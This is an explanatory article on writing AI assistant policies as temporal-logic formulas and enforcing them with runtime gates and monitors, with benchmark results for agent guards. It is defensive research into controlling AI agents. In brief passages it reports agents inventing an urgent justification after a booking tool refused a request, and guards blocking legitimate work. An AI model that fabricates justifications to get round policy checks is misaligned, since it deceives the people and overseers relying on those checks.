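|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G or, less often, putting it in the wrong place. This occurred in 47 of the first student group's 285 answers, 7 of the researchers' 58 and 10 of the second student group's 55.

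About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 read U as W, and so did two researchers. This makes the mistake hard to catch in review. A colleague who checks the U formula against the shop's policy may wrongly believe that it permits an abandoned repair, and approve it.

Few participants confused U with W when writing, but they misused U in other ways. One mistake was to write G(x) U y instead of x U y. In the shop's rule, this gives

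G(*violation* → ((G ¬*deliver*) U *repaired*))

Unless the repair succeeds at the same step as the violation, this formula forbids every later delivery, including that of the replacement.

The participants might have caught some of their errors if they had used a solver, a program that tests formulas automatically. All the students took the same course at one university, and each researcher wrote only two formulas. Still, the formulas were short, and Greenman and colleagues suspect that longer ones cause further mistakes.

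### Language models as translators

A language model can write a first draft of the formula, and three studies have measured how often that draft is correct. Cohen and Peled trained GPT-3.5 on 570 examples of past-time LTL. In *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) gave seven general-purpose models the propositions and counted a formula as correct if a model checker confirmed that it and the reference formula implied each other. Andresel and colleagues used small models that a company can run on its own computers, and added similar sentences that had already been translated to the prompt.

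| Study | Translator | Test set | Correct formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Peled | GPT-3.5 with extra training | 30 sentences about past events | 30% |
| Danso and colleagues | average of seven models and all prompts | 306 sentences based on *Little Tricky Logic* and 141 from textbooks | 24% |
| Danso and colleagues | Claude 4.5 | 56 security requirements | 38% to 59%, depending on the prompt |
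| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70 sentences | 79% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 36 hard sentences | 75%, or 50% without overlapping examples |

The average of 24% includes weak models and very short prompts. Results improved when the models built each formula as a Python structure instead of writing it as text. The best result is just over 61% in the text of the article by Danso and colleagues, but 72% in its summary table. The article's main tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. But some test sentences were public and may have been in the training data, which would make the scores too high.

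The most common serious error was applying a temporal operator to the wrong part of a formula. The result is usually valid LTL, so a syntax checker accepts it.

Choosing the propositions is also part of the translation. When Claude 4.5 had to choose its own propositions for the security requirements, its score fell from 59% to 40% with one prompting method and from 53% to 47% with another, but rose from 38% to 44% with a third. Models sometimes turned a whole compound sentence into one proposition. A shop that did this with "promise a refund or a replacement" could not later write a rule about refunds alone.

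The drop from 75% to 50% in the last row shows how much the translation depends on the stored examples. Of the 36 hard sentences, 15 had the same structure as a stored example, and Andresel and colleagues removed those examples for the second test. Counting defensible readings of ambiguous sentences as correct raises the 50% to 64%. When the researchers changed the formula in a stored example, the model's translation of the matching sentence changed accordingly, so a company can steer the model toward its preferred readings by storing them as examples.

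The wording of a rule can also affect whether it is translated correctly. The best setup translated "Every message is eventually delivered" correctly, but turned "No message is left undelivered" into a formula that requires a delivery at every step. A designer can therefore translate several wordings of a rule and test whether the formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, either at least one formula is wrong or the wordings differ in meaning. Equivalent formulas are only weak evidence that the translation is correct, since the model may make the same mistake every time.

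On the same 36 sentences, letting a person correct parts of the translation raised the accuracy of nl2spec, an earlier system using the model Codex, from 44% to 86%.

### Checks on a draft formula

The simplest check is satisfiability, which asks whether any trace at all satisfies the formula. Andresel and colleagues tried it on three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. As formulas, these are

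G(*request* → F *granted*) ∧ G ¬*granted* ∧ F *request*

and the solver correctly found no trace that satisfies them. When the researchers reworded the middle requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as G ¬*request*. The formulas still contradicted each other, but now the conflict was between G ¬*request* and F *request*, which exposed the mistranslation. If the third requirement had been missing, the check would have found neither problem, because a trace without requests satisfies the other two in both versions.

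Non-triviality is the opposite check. It asks whether any trace violates the formula, since a rule that nothing can violate is useless. An example is the clause

F *escalated* ∨ G ¬*escalated*

which is true of every trace, because the case either reaches a person at some step or never does. The designer has to test each clause separately, since a longer formula that contains this one may still exclude some traces.

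A formula holds vacuously on a run if its trigger never occurs, as on the clean trace earlier. The W formula would hold on such a run even if the designer replaced ¬*deliver* W *repaired* with "false". A vacuity check therefore tests whether all the recorded runs satisfy the stronger formula G ¬*violation*. If they do, the runs provide no evidence for the rest of the rule.

Even a formula whose trigger can occur may forbid something the policy allows. To test for this, the designer can describe a run that the policy clearly permits and check whether the formula is satisfiable together with it. In the shop's case, a candidate fails and a replacement goes out at the next step:

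F(*violation* ∧ ¬*repaired* ∧ X(*repaired* ∧ *deliver*))

The W formula passes. The mistaken formula with G ¬*deliver* inside U is satisfiable by itself and together with F *violation*, but not together with this run. At the violation, no repair has succeeded yet, so the formula forbids any delivery from then on, but the run delivers the replacement one step later.

An inclusion check compares the draft with a rule that the designer already trusts. It asks whether every trace that satisfies the draft also satisfies the trusted rule. Suppose the shop trusts

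G(*violation* → ¬*deliver*)

which forbids delivery at the step of a violation. The W formula fails this check. A solver would return a trace with a step at which *violation*, *repaired* and *deliver* are all true, because *repaired* ends the ban on delivery immediately. Adding G(*repaired* → ¬*violation*) closes the gap. The version without G still fails after this addition, since it allows a delivery and a violation together at step 1.

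*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) describes *AutoSafeLTL*, a system that automates this check. A language model writes a formula for a task, and a program compares it with a set of trusted rules. If the formula allows a trace that breaks the rules, that trace is used to correct the formula. Users can add new rules and prioritize the most important checks. A formula that passes may still misstate the task or be too strict. For example, G ¬*deliver* passes the shop's check even though it forbids every reply.

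A person has to choose between readings by judging example traces. A solver can find a useful trace, one that satisfies the W formula but not the U formula, such as the abandoned repair in the first table. The designer can show it to the shop's manager as an ordinary chat log and ask whether the assistant broke the policy, so the manager doesn't need to know LTL. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLMon, that generates several readings of a requirement and uses such traces to help the user choose.

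### A consistent formula for the wrong rule

Suppose the policy was meant to hold back only the reply that failed. A customer who asks about a refund and about opening hours should then get the opening hours while the refund reply is being repaired. The W formula blocks both replies, even though it is satisfiable and non-trivial, permits the replacement to go out, and does not come from a misunderstanding of LTL. With the addition about *repaired*, it also passes the inclusion check.

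A trace with two questions would reveal the mistake, but somebody has to think to include one. A solver finds differences only between formulas the designer has written down, and here nobody has written the right one. The inclusion check has a similar weakness, because it relies on the designer's trusted rule being correct.

Testing the gate against the formula may not reveal that the formula misstates the policy. Greenman and colleagues point out that a system and its formula can be wrong in the same way, in which case no counterexample appears. This is likely if one programmer writes the gate and the formula from the same misreading of the policy.

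### What a formula leaves out

Even a careful translation into LTL may lose parts of a social rule. One customer-service rule from Alamdari and colleagues requires an assistant to greet the customer warmly and state its identification number before continuing. LTL expresses the order of events well, but it reduces "warmly" to a yes-or-no proposition. The same cheerful greeting may suit someone asking about opening hours and annoy someone whose order has arrived broken twice.

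Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which earlier work calls the "Formalism Trap", in which a formal representation fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept. They add that the choice of what to encode also reflects whose interests come first. For example, the shop's promise rule protects the shop from unauthorised promises but doesn't ensure that customers receive the refunds they are owed.

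The main reply to this objection is that people can dispute an explicit rule. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument by Lam and others that audits need explicit, verifiable criteria instead of vague judgements that a system is "fair" or "safe". A customer can hardly disprove the shop's general claim that its assistant is careful with refunds. But if the shop publishes ¬*promise* W *verified*, a customer can produce a chat log that violates the formula, and a consumer group can object that the formula never requires the shop to pay.

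This reply is convincing about the rules the formula contains, but less convincing about the rules it omits, because a missing rule never produces a violation in the log. The reply also assumes that the people affected can read the formula, and even the researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested explained 15% of formulas wrongly. The shop could publish a few examples of permitted and forbidden conversations beside each formula, so that customers can object to a rule without learning LTL.

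## What can LTL not express about natural-language output?

LTL cannot state some rules that a shop might reasonably want. It can express exactly the properties that first-order logic can state about a sequence of steps, an equivalence that *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) credits to Kamp and to Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi. A first-order formula can refer to every step or to some step, compare the order of two steps, and test which propositions are true at a step. The shop's promise rule, for example, reads "for every step i at which *promise* is true, there is a step j ≤ i at which *verified* is true". This first-order language has no arithmetic on step numbers, no variables for names or amounts of money, and no way to refer to another run.

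### Every second reply

Suppose the shop wants a notice that the customer is talking to a machine in the first reply, the third, the fifth and so on, and permits the notice in the other replies too. If each step is one reply, *notice* must be true at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. An obvious attempt is

*notice* ∧ G(*notice* → X X *notice*)

but this is too strict. If the assistant happens to include the notice at step 1, the formula requires it at every odd step from then on.

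Wolper (1983), in *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, proved that temporal logic can't express some properties that are easy to write as regular expressions. (A regular expression is a pattern built by joining, repeating and choosing between simpler patterns.) *Reasoning about Infinite Computation Paths* cites him for the example of a proposition that holds at least at every other step.

1. Let trace i be the trace in which *notice* is false at step i and true at every other step. It complies exactly when i is odd.
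2. Take any formula with n occurrences of X. It has the same value on every trace i with i > n. Each X discards the first step, which turns trace i into trace i − 1, so n of them can't reach the gap. A U can search as far as the gap, but it passes only identical steps on the way, and one more of them doesn't change the result.
3. The formula therefore has the same value on traces n + 1 and n + 2. One of them complies and the other doesn't, so the formula doesn't express the rule.

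A slightly weaker rule, G(*notice* ∨ X *notice*), is easy to write in LTL. It forbids two successive replies without the notice, which may be all the shop needs.

If the shop does need the exact rule, linear dynamic logic can state it. This logic attaches regular expressions to "always" and "eventually". As *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) defines it, [r] φ holds if φ is true after every beginning of the trace that matches the pattern r. The rule becomes

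[(true · true)∗] *notice*

where the star repeats "any two steps" zero or more times. The star is what LTL lacks. On finite sequences, LTL defines exactly the star-free languages, as *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) notes. Those are the sets of sequences that a regular expression can describe without the star, provided it may also say "everything except". *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) recommends the finite-trace version of linear dynamic logic for the same reason.

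The stronger logic costs the gate very little. Its formulas still have finite-state monitors, and the monitor for this rule needs one bit to track whether the current step is even. Alternatively, the gate can record that bit as a proposition and stay within LTL:

*even* ∧ G(*even* → X ¬*even*) ∧ G(¬*even* → X *even*) ∧ G(*even* → *notice*)

The formula fixes the value of *even* at every step, so a solver can still reason about the whole rule.

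*On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives an algebraic condition that a program can check to determine whether a rule on finite sequences has this problem. To pass, a rule must have a number n such that repeating any block of steps n times always has the same effect as repeating it n + 1 times. The notice rule fails because one more step always turns even into odd. A rule that passes may still have an unwieldy formula, since the translation from automata to formulas that *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* attributes to Wilke can increase the size doubly exponentially. A designer who already has a small automaton for a rule may do better to keep it.

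### Brackets inside brackets

Suppose the assistant also produces order summaries in a data format with nested brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The gate reads the text one token at a time. An LTL formula can check brackets nested up to any fixed depth, but no single formula can check every depth.

Linear dynamic logic can't express that brackets are balanced either, because no finite-state monitor can check it. Such a monitor must reach the same state after two different numbers of opening brackets, say i and j. If i closing brackets follow, it must give the same verdict in both cases, although only the text with i opening brackets is balanced.

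LTL lacks a stack, a memory that grows with each opening bracket and shrinks with each closing one. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) compares versions of LTL whose operators use increasingly powerful patterns. Regular expressions let LTL express more properties, and patterns with a stack let it express still more. An algorithm can still decide whether some trace satisfies a formula if the symbol alone determines whether the stack grows or shrinks, as with brackets, but not if the machine's state can also affect the stack.

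In practice the designer puts a parser into the labeller. The parser reads the complete reply and sets one proposition, *balanced*, and the rule is

G(*deliver* → *balanced*)

This works and is the sensible choice for a gate that holds complete replies. But unlike *even*, *balanced* has no definition inside the formula. A solver treats it as a fact that could be true or false at any step, whatever the other propositions are. If another rule requires a summary to end with an opening bracket, the two rules conflict, but the satisfiability check from the previous section won't find the conflict unless the designer encodes it by hand. A proof about the gate also no longer covers the brackets themselves, so it still holds even if a bug in the parser gives *balanced* the wrong value.

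### The same recipient

An LTL formula has a fixed, finite list of propositions. The proposition *refund* can record that a refund goes out, but not which account receives it. The designer could write a copy of the rule for each of three known accounts, but not for the accounts that a shop's new customers open after the formula is written.

First-order temporal logic gives propositions arguments and lets a formula refer to every possible value:

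∀x (¬*refund*(x) W *paid*(x))

No refund may go to an account until that account has paid the shop. This is the promise rule applied to each account separately. A monitor can check it by creating a small record for each account when that account first appears in the trace.

A register automaton is another way to handle data. It is a finite-state machine with a few storage places, called registers, whose contents it can compare with new values. One register is enough to check "this refund goes to the same account as the last payment". The automaton can't add, though, so it doesn't help with "at most €500 a day to any recipient".

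Ray therefore adds a counter for each combination of recipient and day. The gate computes what the total would be after a proposed transfer and blocks the transfer if the result exceeds the cap. On one day this might give:

| Recipient | Proposed amount | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €200 | €200 | allow |
| B | €400 | €400 | allow |
| A | €250 | €450 | allow |
| A | €100 | €550 | block |
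| A | €50 | €500 | allow |

The blocked transfer doesn't count towards A's total, so the smaller one can still go through.

The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that could supply it could start a new day whenever it reached the cap. A daily cap also permits €500 just before midnight and another €500 just after. A rolling limit over the past 24 hours would prevent this, but old transfers would have to drop out of the total, and Ray's counters for such caps only go up.

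### Which counter rules a program can analyse

A gate can apply almost any rule with counters, since each step takes only a little arithmetic. Checking such a rule before deployment is harder. Ray considers whether any trace can violate the rule, which is the non-triviality question from the previous section. An algorithm can always answer this for LTL, but Ray proves that no algorithm can answer it for all rules with two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero.

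The proof uses two-counter machines, simple programs with two whole-number variables that they can increase, decrease and test for zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one will stop. Ray turns each machine into a rule that some trace violates if and only if the machine stops. An algorithm for non-triviality would therefore decide which machines stop, so no such algorithm exists.

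The check becomes possible again under three main restrictions:

- counters only go up;
- each test compares one counter, or the counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number;
- the rule treats each recipient separately and in the same way.

For the €500 cap, the exact total doesn't matter once it exceeds €500, so the analysis needs only the values from 0 to 500 and one more for "over". Since any violation concerns a single recipient, the analysis needs to follow only one recipient, even if the shop has a million. Ray shows that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the length of the rule. Per-recipient caps, quotas, identity checks before access and bans on sending after a customer withdraws consent all meet these restrictions.

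Some rules compare two counters, such as "the shop never refunds more items than customers have returned". Both counts only go up, but their difference can go up and down, and testing whether the counts are equal is the same as testing whether the difference is zero. With two such pairs of counters, a designer could rebuild the two-counter machine, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary two-counter machine halts. A shop can still enforce the refund rule, which needs only one pair. But if it wants a tool that can check every rule its staff might write, the rule language has to exclude comparisons between counters. These results are proofs about a rule language, and Ray doesn't test how many real policies that language can express.

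### Clock time and rates

An earlier section limited elapsed time with a *timeout* proposition, which moves the clock into the labeller much as *balanced* does with the parser. Metric temporal logic (MTL) keeps the time limit in the formula by putting an interval on the operator:

G(*request* → F[0, 24 h] *answered*)

Timed propositional temporal logic (TPTL) can also store the time of one step and compare it with the time of a later one. This suits a limit that spans several events, such as "within 24 hours of the request, someone checks the case and a payment follows". In *On the Expressiveness of TPTL and MTL*, Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey prove that TPTL is strictly more expressive than MTL, settling a 15-year-old conjecture.

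Adding time limits to LTL still doesn't provide a way to count events. For example, "at most five messages in any hour" forbids a sixth message within an hour of the first. Hirshfeld and Rabinovich (2007) prove in *Expressiveness of Metric Modalities for Continuous Time* that, over continuous time, no operator of the form "at least n times within the next unit of time" can be defined from the ones for smaller n, and that no logic with finitely many operators can express all of them. This matters less for a log that records time in whole seconds, because LTL can then express any particular limit, though the formula is very long.

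LTL has the same difficulty with rates. Suppose the shop wants no more than 50 false alarms in any 1,000 successive checks. Kekatos and colleagues note in their survey of fact-checking that past-time LTL cannot add up numbers. Because the window has a fixed length, a formula could in principle list every permitted pattern of false alarms, but there are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to place 50 false alarms among 1,000 checks. A program that enforces the limit needs to store only the last 1,000 results and a running count. Kekatos and colleagues recommend either metric first-order logic with aggregation, which adds sums and averages to the time limits and variables above, or a stream language, which computes new sequences of numbers from the log.

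If the limit applies to the whole run, so that at most one in twenty of all checks so far may have been false alarms, even an unlimited list wouldn't help. The longer the gate runs without a false alarm, the more false alarms the rule then allows, so the monitor must store a number that can grow without bound. The rule also compares two counters, which puts it outside the restrictions in Ray's analysis.

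None of these logics can identify a false alarm, because the labeller gives false and correct alarms the same label. False alarms can be counted only after a human reviewer or some other check adds a later decision to the log.

### The risk of a future violation

A shop might want its gate to step in when a conversation has more than a 10% chance of ending in a violation. A trace can't show that probability, because it records only what happened in one run. The rule requires a model of how runs usually continue.

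*ProbGuard* learns such a model from recorded runs. It describes each moment by the truth values of a few chosen propositions and treats each combination of values as a state of a Markov chain. It estimates the chance of moving from one state to another by counting how often that move occurs in the runs.

Suppose a shop's recordings give the following chain. An ordinary conversation closes without trouble 90% of the time and turns into a dispute the other 10%. A dispute closes without trouble 80% of the time and leads to a violation the other 20%. An ordinary conversation then stays safe with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and a dispute stays safe with probability 0.8.

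The CTL rule AG ¬*unsafe* means that no possible continuation is unsafe. It is false in both states, so it doesn't distinguish them. PCTL, a probabilistic version of CTL, can instead set a minimum probability that G ¬*unsafe* holds from the current state on. If the shop sets that minimum at 0.9, the monitor leaves ordinary conversations alone and intervenes in disputes.

An event missing from the recordings may be rare rather than impossible, so ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition that a domain expert considers possible. If a state has two possible successors and all 18 recorded transitions from it went to the safe one, the estimated chance of moving to the unsafe one is 1/20.

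In tests with a simulated household robot run by the language model GPT-4o-mini, adding a warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% and kept about 80% of the completed tasks. A stricter setting that halted the robot reduced unsafe behaviour by about 94%, but the robot completed fewer tasks. In a driving simulator, the monitor gave up to 15.8 seconds' warning at a threshold that raised no false alarms. In some scenarios, the warning time depended heavily on the threshold. Before one collision, the monitor gave 0.34 seconds' warning when the required probability of staying safe was 0.3, and almost 24 seconds' warning when that probability was 0.7.

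The paper also proves a bound on the error of the estimated probability, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. In the driving tests, the formula for the required number of samples squares a factor of about 10⁷ to 10⁸. The researchers recorded 30 runs per scenario, which they describe as well below what certification would need. The results show that the warnings are useful, but a reported probability of 0.86 therefore has no guaranteed margin of error. A warning, like a block, can also change what the agent does next, and the recordings don't cover that.

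### The same answer for every name

A shop may want refund decisions not to depend on the customer's name. Suppose the assistant approves Anna's request and refuses an otherwise identical one from Amina. Neither log breaks the rule by itself, since approving both requests or refusing both would have been fair.

This shows that no LTL formula can express the rule. The formula would have to accept every run of a shop that approves all such requests, including Anna's, and every run of a shop that refuses them all, including Amina's. It would then also accept both runs of the shop that approves Anna's request and refuses Amina's, which the rule forbids.

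LTL formulas define sets of traces. A rule about how traces relate to each other is a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces, one for each way a system may behave as a whole. The logic HyperLTL extends LTL with variables for whole runs. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is

∀π ∀π′ ((*approve*(π) ↔ *approve*(π′)) W *different*(π, π′))

where π and π′ stand for any two runs, ↔ means "has the same truth value as", and *different* is true when the customers' messages at that step differ in more than the name. The decisions must agree until the conversations diverge for some other reason. Hyperproperties also divide into safety and liveness. This one is a safety hyperproperty, because the beginnings of two runs are enough to prove a violation.

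A gate can turn the comparison into an ordinary proposition by running the model twice, once with the real name and once with another, and setting *same* to true if the decisions agree. The rule is then G(*deliver* → *same*). This doubles the computation and tests only the names the shop thought to try.

Randomness is a bigger problem. If the model approves 90% of one kind of request at random, regardless of the name, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, so the gate would block many replies from an unbiased model. Holding the model's random choices fixed removes some of this noise. Otherwise the shop has to compare approval rates over many runs, which requires probabilities as well as a comparison between runs.

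Hiding the name from the model is often simpler. The gate can replace it with a placeholder before the model reads the message and put it back in the reply, as in the earlier example of the secret file. The decision then can't depend on the name itself, though an email address or writing style may still suggest it.

### Truth and harm

"Never tell a customer anything false" looks like the simplest rule of all:

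G(*deliver* → *true_statement*)

The formula is an invariant, and none of the extensions above would improve it. The whole difficulty is deciding whether the proposition holds. Even a perfect answer might not be enough, because a statement can be true and still mislead. Kekatos and colleagues cite work by Chan and others on claims that are logically sound but lead readers to infer more than the evidence supports. If the assistant has refused a refund but tells the customer that "refunds usually arrive within two days", the sentence may be accurate, but the customer will expect the money.

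In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask when a program can decide such propositions without error. They define a policy as a set of forbidden strings, and call it decidable if some algorithm can tell whether any given string is in the set. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and an output and always finishes with a decision to block or pass. It is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Their main theorem states that if the model can produce every finite string, given the right prompt and random choices, then an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.

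One direction is immediate, since a guard can run the algorithm. For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists and we want to know whether the policy forbids a string w.

1. Go through all combinations of prompts and random choices until the model produces w. The search ends because the model can produce every string.
2. Give the guard that prompt together with w.
3. The guard is exact, so its decision is the answer.

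These steps are an algorithm for the policy, so the policy is decidable. The theorem also shows that every guard for an undecidable policy is wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm for the policy. A guard that never misses a forbidden output must therefore block infinitely many permitted ones.

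The line between decidable and undecidable policies doesn't always fall where one might expect.

| The policy forbids | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| any text with a phrase from a fixed list | yes |
| any text with unbalanced brackets | yes |
| false statements of arithmetic that use only addition | yes |
| false statements of arithmetic that use addition and multiplication | no |
| scripts that delete a file within their first 1,000 steps | yes |
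| scripts that ever delete a file | no |

The last row follows from the halting problem. For any program, we can write a script that runs the program and then deletes a file. The script deletes the file if and only if the program finishes, so a procedure that could always tell whether a script deletes a file could also tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible. If scripts are limited to 1,000 steps, the guard can check by running them in isolation.

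Amer and colleagues note that the theorem counts strings and sets no lower limit on the average error. For any distribution of outputs and any small δ, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 1 − δ of what the model produces. A guard that passes the permitted strings in this set and blocks everything else never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one with probability below δ. Such a guard always exists, but no single algorithm can construct it for every finite set of strings.

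Real models also have a maximum output length, so only finitely many outputs are possible. An exact guard therefore exists for any policy, at least as an enormous table. The theorem doesn't rule out a perfect guard for a deployed shop assistant, but it does refute the general promise that better engineering will eventually produce one for every well-defined policy. For a shop, the measured error rates of its labeller matter more than the theorem.

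A low average error is weak evidence that a guard will stop attackers, who choose their inputs. Amer and colleagues calculate a minimum expected loss per use by multiplying the share of uses that are attacks, the chance that an attack gets a forbidden output through, and the smallest loss when one does. If 1% of uses are attacks, 20% of those succeed and each success costs at least €1,000, the expected loss is at least €2 per use, however accurate the guard is on ordinary conversations. They recommend expressing a requirement about meaning as a tolerated error rate for a specified kind of use and a specified attacker.

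### Judging text and stopping actions

No guard can tell for every script, from its text alone, whether it will ever delete a file, but a monitor can run the script and stop it when it tries to. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor is exact, meaning that it prevents every action listed as forbidden and never stops a script that wouldn't have performed one. The monitor only has to recognise the script's next action, so it doesn't need to predict anything.

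As in Schneider's example of sending messages, this works only if the designer finds every harmful action and the monitor can stop each one. Some harm also consists of steps that each look ordinary. For instance, writing a file is usually harmless, but the file's contents may be harmful.

This favours putting the strictest rules on tool calls, such as payments, regardless of what the assistant has written to the customer. The same approach doesn't work for a false statement, because delivering the text is the violation. The gate has no later action to stop, so it has to check what the reply means before sending it. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor in this position has the same limit as a guard.

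## How well have temporal-logic gates worked in experiments?

In benchmark tests, gates with temporal rules have prevented most of the violations they were built to catch, usually with little or no loss of completed tasks. Nearly all of these tests concern tool calls and safety properties, so there is little evidence on free text and even less on liveness.

The approach came from robotics. Safety Chip, a 2024 system for robots directed by language models, compiled LTL formulas into a filter that removed unsafe actions from the robot's choices. Four later systems apply the idea to software agents and chat assistants:

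- Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, checks a tool call while the model is generating it.
- ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, checks each complete tool call before it runs.
- Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, describe a gate that also advises the agent on what to do next.
- Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, search conversations for forbidden patterns that may span two turns.

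| System | What it checks | Rule language | Who wrote the formulas | Where the labels come from | What the tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | tool calls | its own, translated into first-order logic | the researchers, or a language model in one test | parsed calls, tool outputs and database lookups | mainly safety |
| ContrAgent | tool calls | LTLf with counters | a language model, with human review | fixed tests on calls, results and text | mainly safety |
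| MENTOR | tool calls | LTLf with limits on arguments | a language model | parsed calls, plus a language model for free text | safety, and duties due before the agent finishes |
| SpecGuard | conversations | LTLf | the researchers | fixed text patterns | safety |

### What 100% conformance means

Agent-C's rules use predicates such as *Before* and *After* instead of LTL operators. For example, one rule allows an agent to read a file only if it has already opened it. Because the predicates can compare arguments, the language can express rules about "the same file" or "the same customer", which ordinary LTL can't.

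When the model proposes a call, a solver looks for a continuation of the trace that includes the call and satisfies every rule. If the solver doesn't find one, Agent-C discards the call. A check that times out can therefore block a call that follows the rules, but it can't let through one that breaks them. With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate from the start of the rejected call. Commercial providers don't give access to the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt.

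Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each domain, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. On open-weight models, they compared Agent-C with two other guards. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether the agent follows a written policy, and AgentSpec applies fixed rules that a programmer writes. The table gives the retail results.

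| Agent | Guard | Ordinary runs that conform | Ordinary runs that conform and complete the task | Harmful adversarial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
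| GPT-5 | none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

Agent-C also reached 100% conformance on the airline tasks and with smaller Qwen3 models, meaning that every trace satisfied the policies as the researchers had encoded them. Agent-C rejects any call that the solver can't reconcile with those rules, so a working implementation should score 100% whatever the model generates. The result is good evidence that the software works, but it doesn't show that the encoded rules match the written policy.

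The zero in the last column adds little to this, because Kamath and colleagues count a run as harmful only if it breaks the policy and also achieves the attacker's goal. A run that conforms to the policy therefore can't count as harmful.

One label also depends on what the agent reports. The policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before certain changes, but customers confirm in ordinary language, not through a tool call. The researchers therefore gave the agent an extra tool, *action_confirmed*, which records the customer's approval in the trace. A rule that requires this call guarantees only that the agent reported a confirmation, so the trace still conforms if the agent mistakes "I'll think about it" for a yes.

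In a further test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, the retail results were identical to those with the hand-written rules, at 100% conformance and 42.1% of tasks completed. The completion rate is the better evidence that the translation was sound, because badly wrong rules would probably have blocked some calls the tasks needed. Claude's rules contained some unnecessary checks.

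A test of a gate is more informative when the right answers don't come from the gate's own formulas. ContrAgent's live test used a benchmark that specifies which tasks the policy permits, and MENTOR's tests used the benchmarks' own compliance checks. Neither system scored 100% overall.

### The cost in completed tasks

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark with written procedures for seven organisations, including a bank, a library and a hotel. They ran 40 tasks for each organisation with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks were permitted and others forbidden, so the test measured both false blocks and misses.

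| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure added to the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The language-model judge was as safe as ContrAgent but blocked most legitimate work. When the procedure was added to the prompt, the completion rate on permitted tasks fell from 87% with one or two constraints to 18% with ten or more, while ContrAgent's never fell below 77%.

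ContrAgent's ability to block forbidden tasks also depended less on the quality of the agent. When the researchers switched to a weaker Gemini model, the share of forbidden tasks blocked fell from 94% to 45% with the procedure in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. The share of permitted tasks completed with ContrAgent still fell from 90% to 68%, because a gate doesn't improve the agent's ability to complete tasks.

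Two of the paper's three authors are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's open-source software, so an independent replication of the test would be valuable.

Agent-C's completion figures include a task only if the run also followed the rules, so an unguarded agent gets no credit for finishing a task by breaking one. A higher figure with the gate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that more customers got what they asked for. Agent-C also didn't always have the higher figure. On the airline tasks with Qwen3 32B, it completed 35.8% and AgentSpec completed 38.7%.

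A gate can also leave an agent stuck. In one of MENTOR's test tasks, a user asks for business class on a 90-minute flight, which the company's travel manual allows only for an urgent business need. The agent should book economy instead. AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked. In another task, DynaGuard wrongly required the user's confirmation and blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups. Without a guard, agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool rejected their request.

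MENTOR tries to prevent this by suggesting a permitted call. It uses the same kind of game as shield synthesis, with the agent as one player and the tools' responses as the other. From this game it computes which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the agent closer to finishing. It then intervenes in one of two ways:

- the *prompt shield* returns a message with the rule that the agent broke and a call that would be allowed, such as the same booking in economy;
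- the *token shield* also changes the model's probabilities as it generates a call, setting those of forbidden calls to zero and raising those of useful ones.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as solved only if all five runs succeeded. The table gives the results in two domains for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model. Progent, another baseline, has a language model write rules about the arguments of individual calls.

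| Guard | Company operations (47 tasks) | Retail (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 16% |
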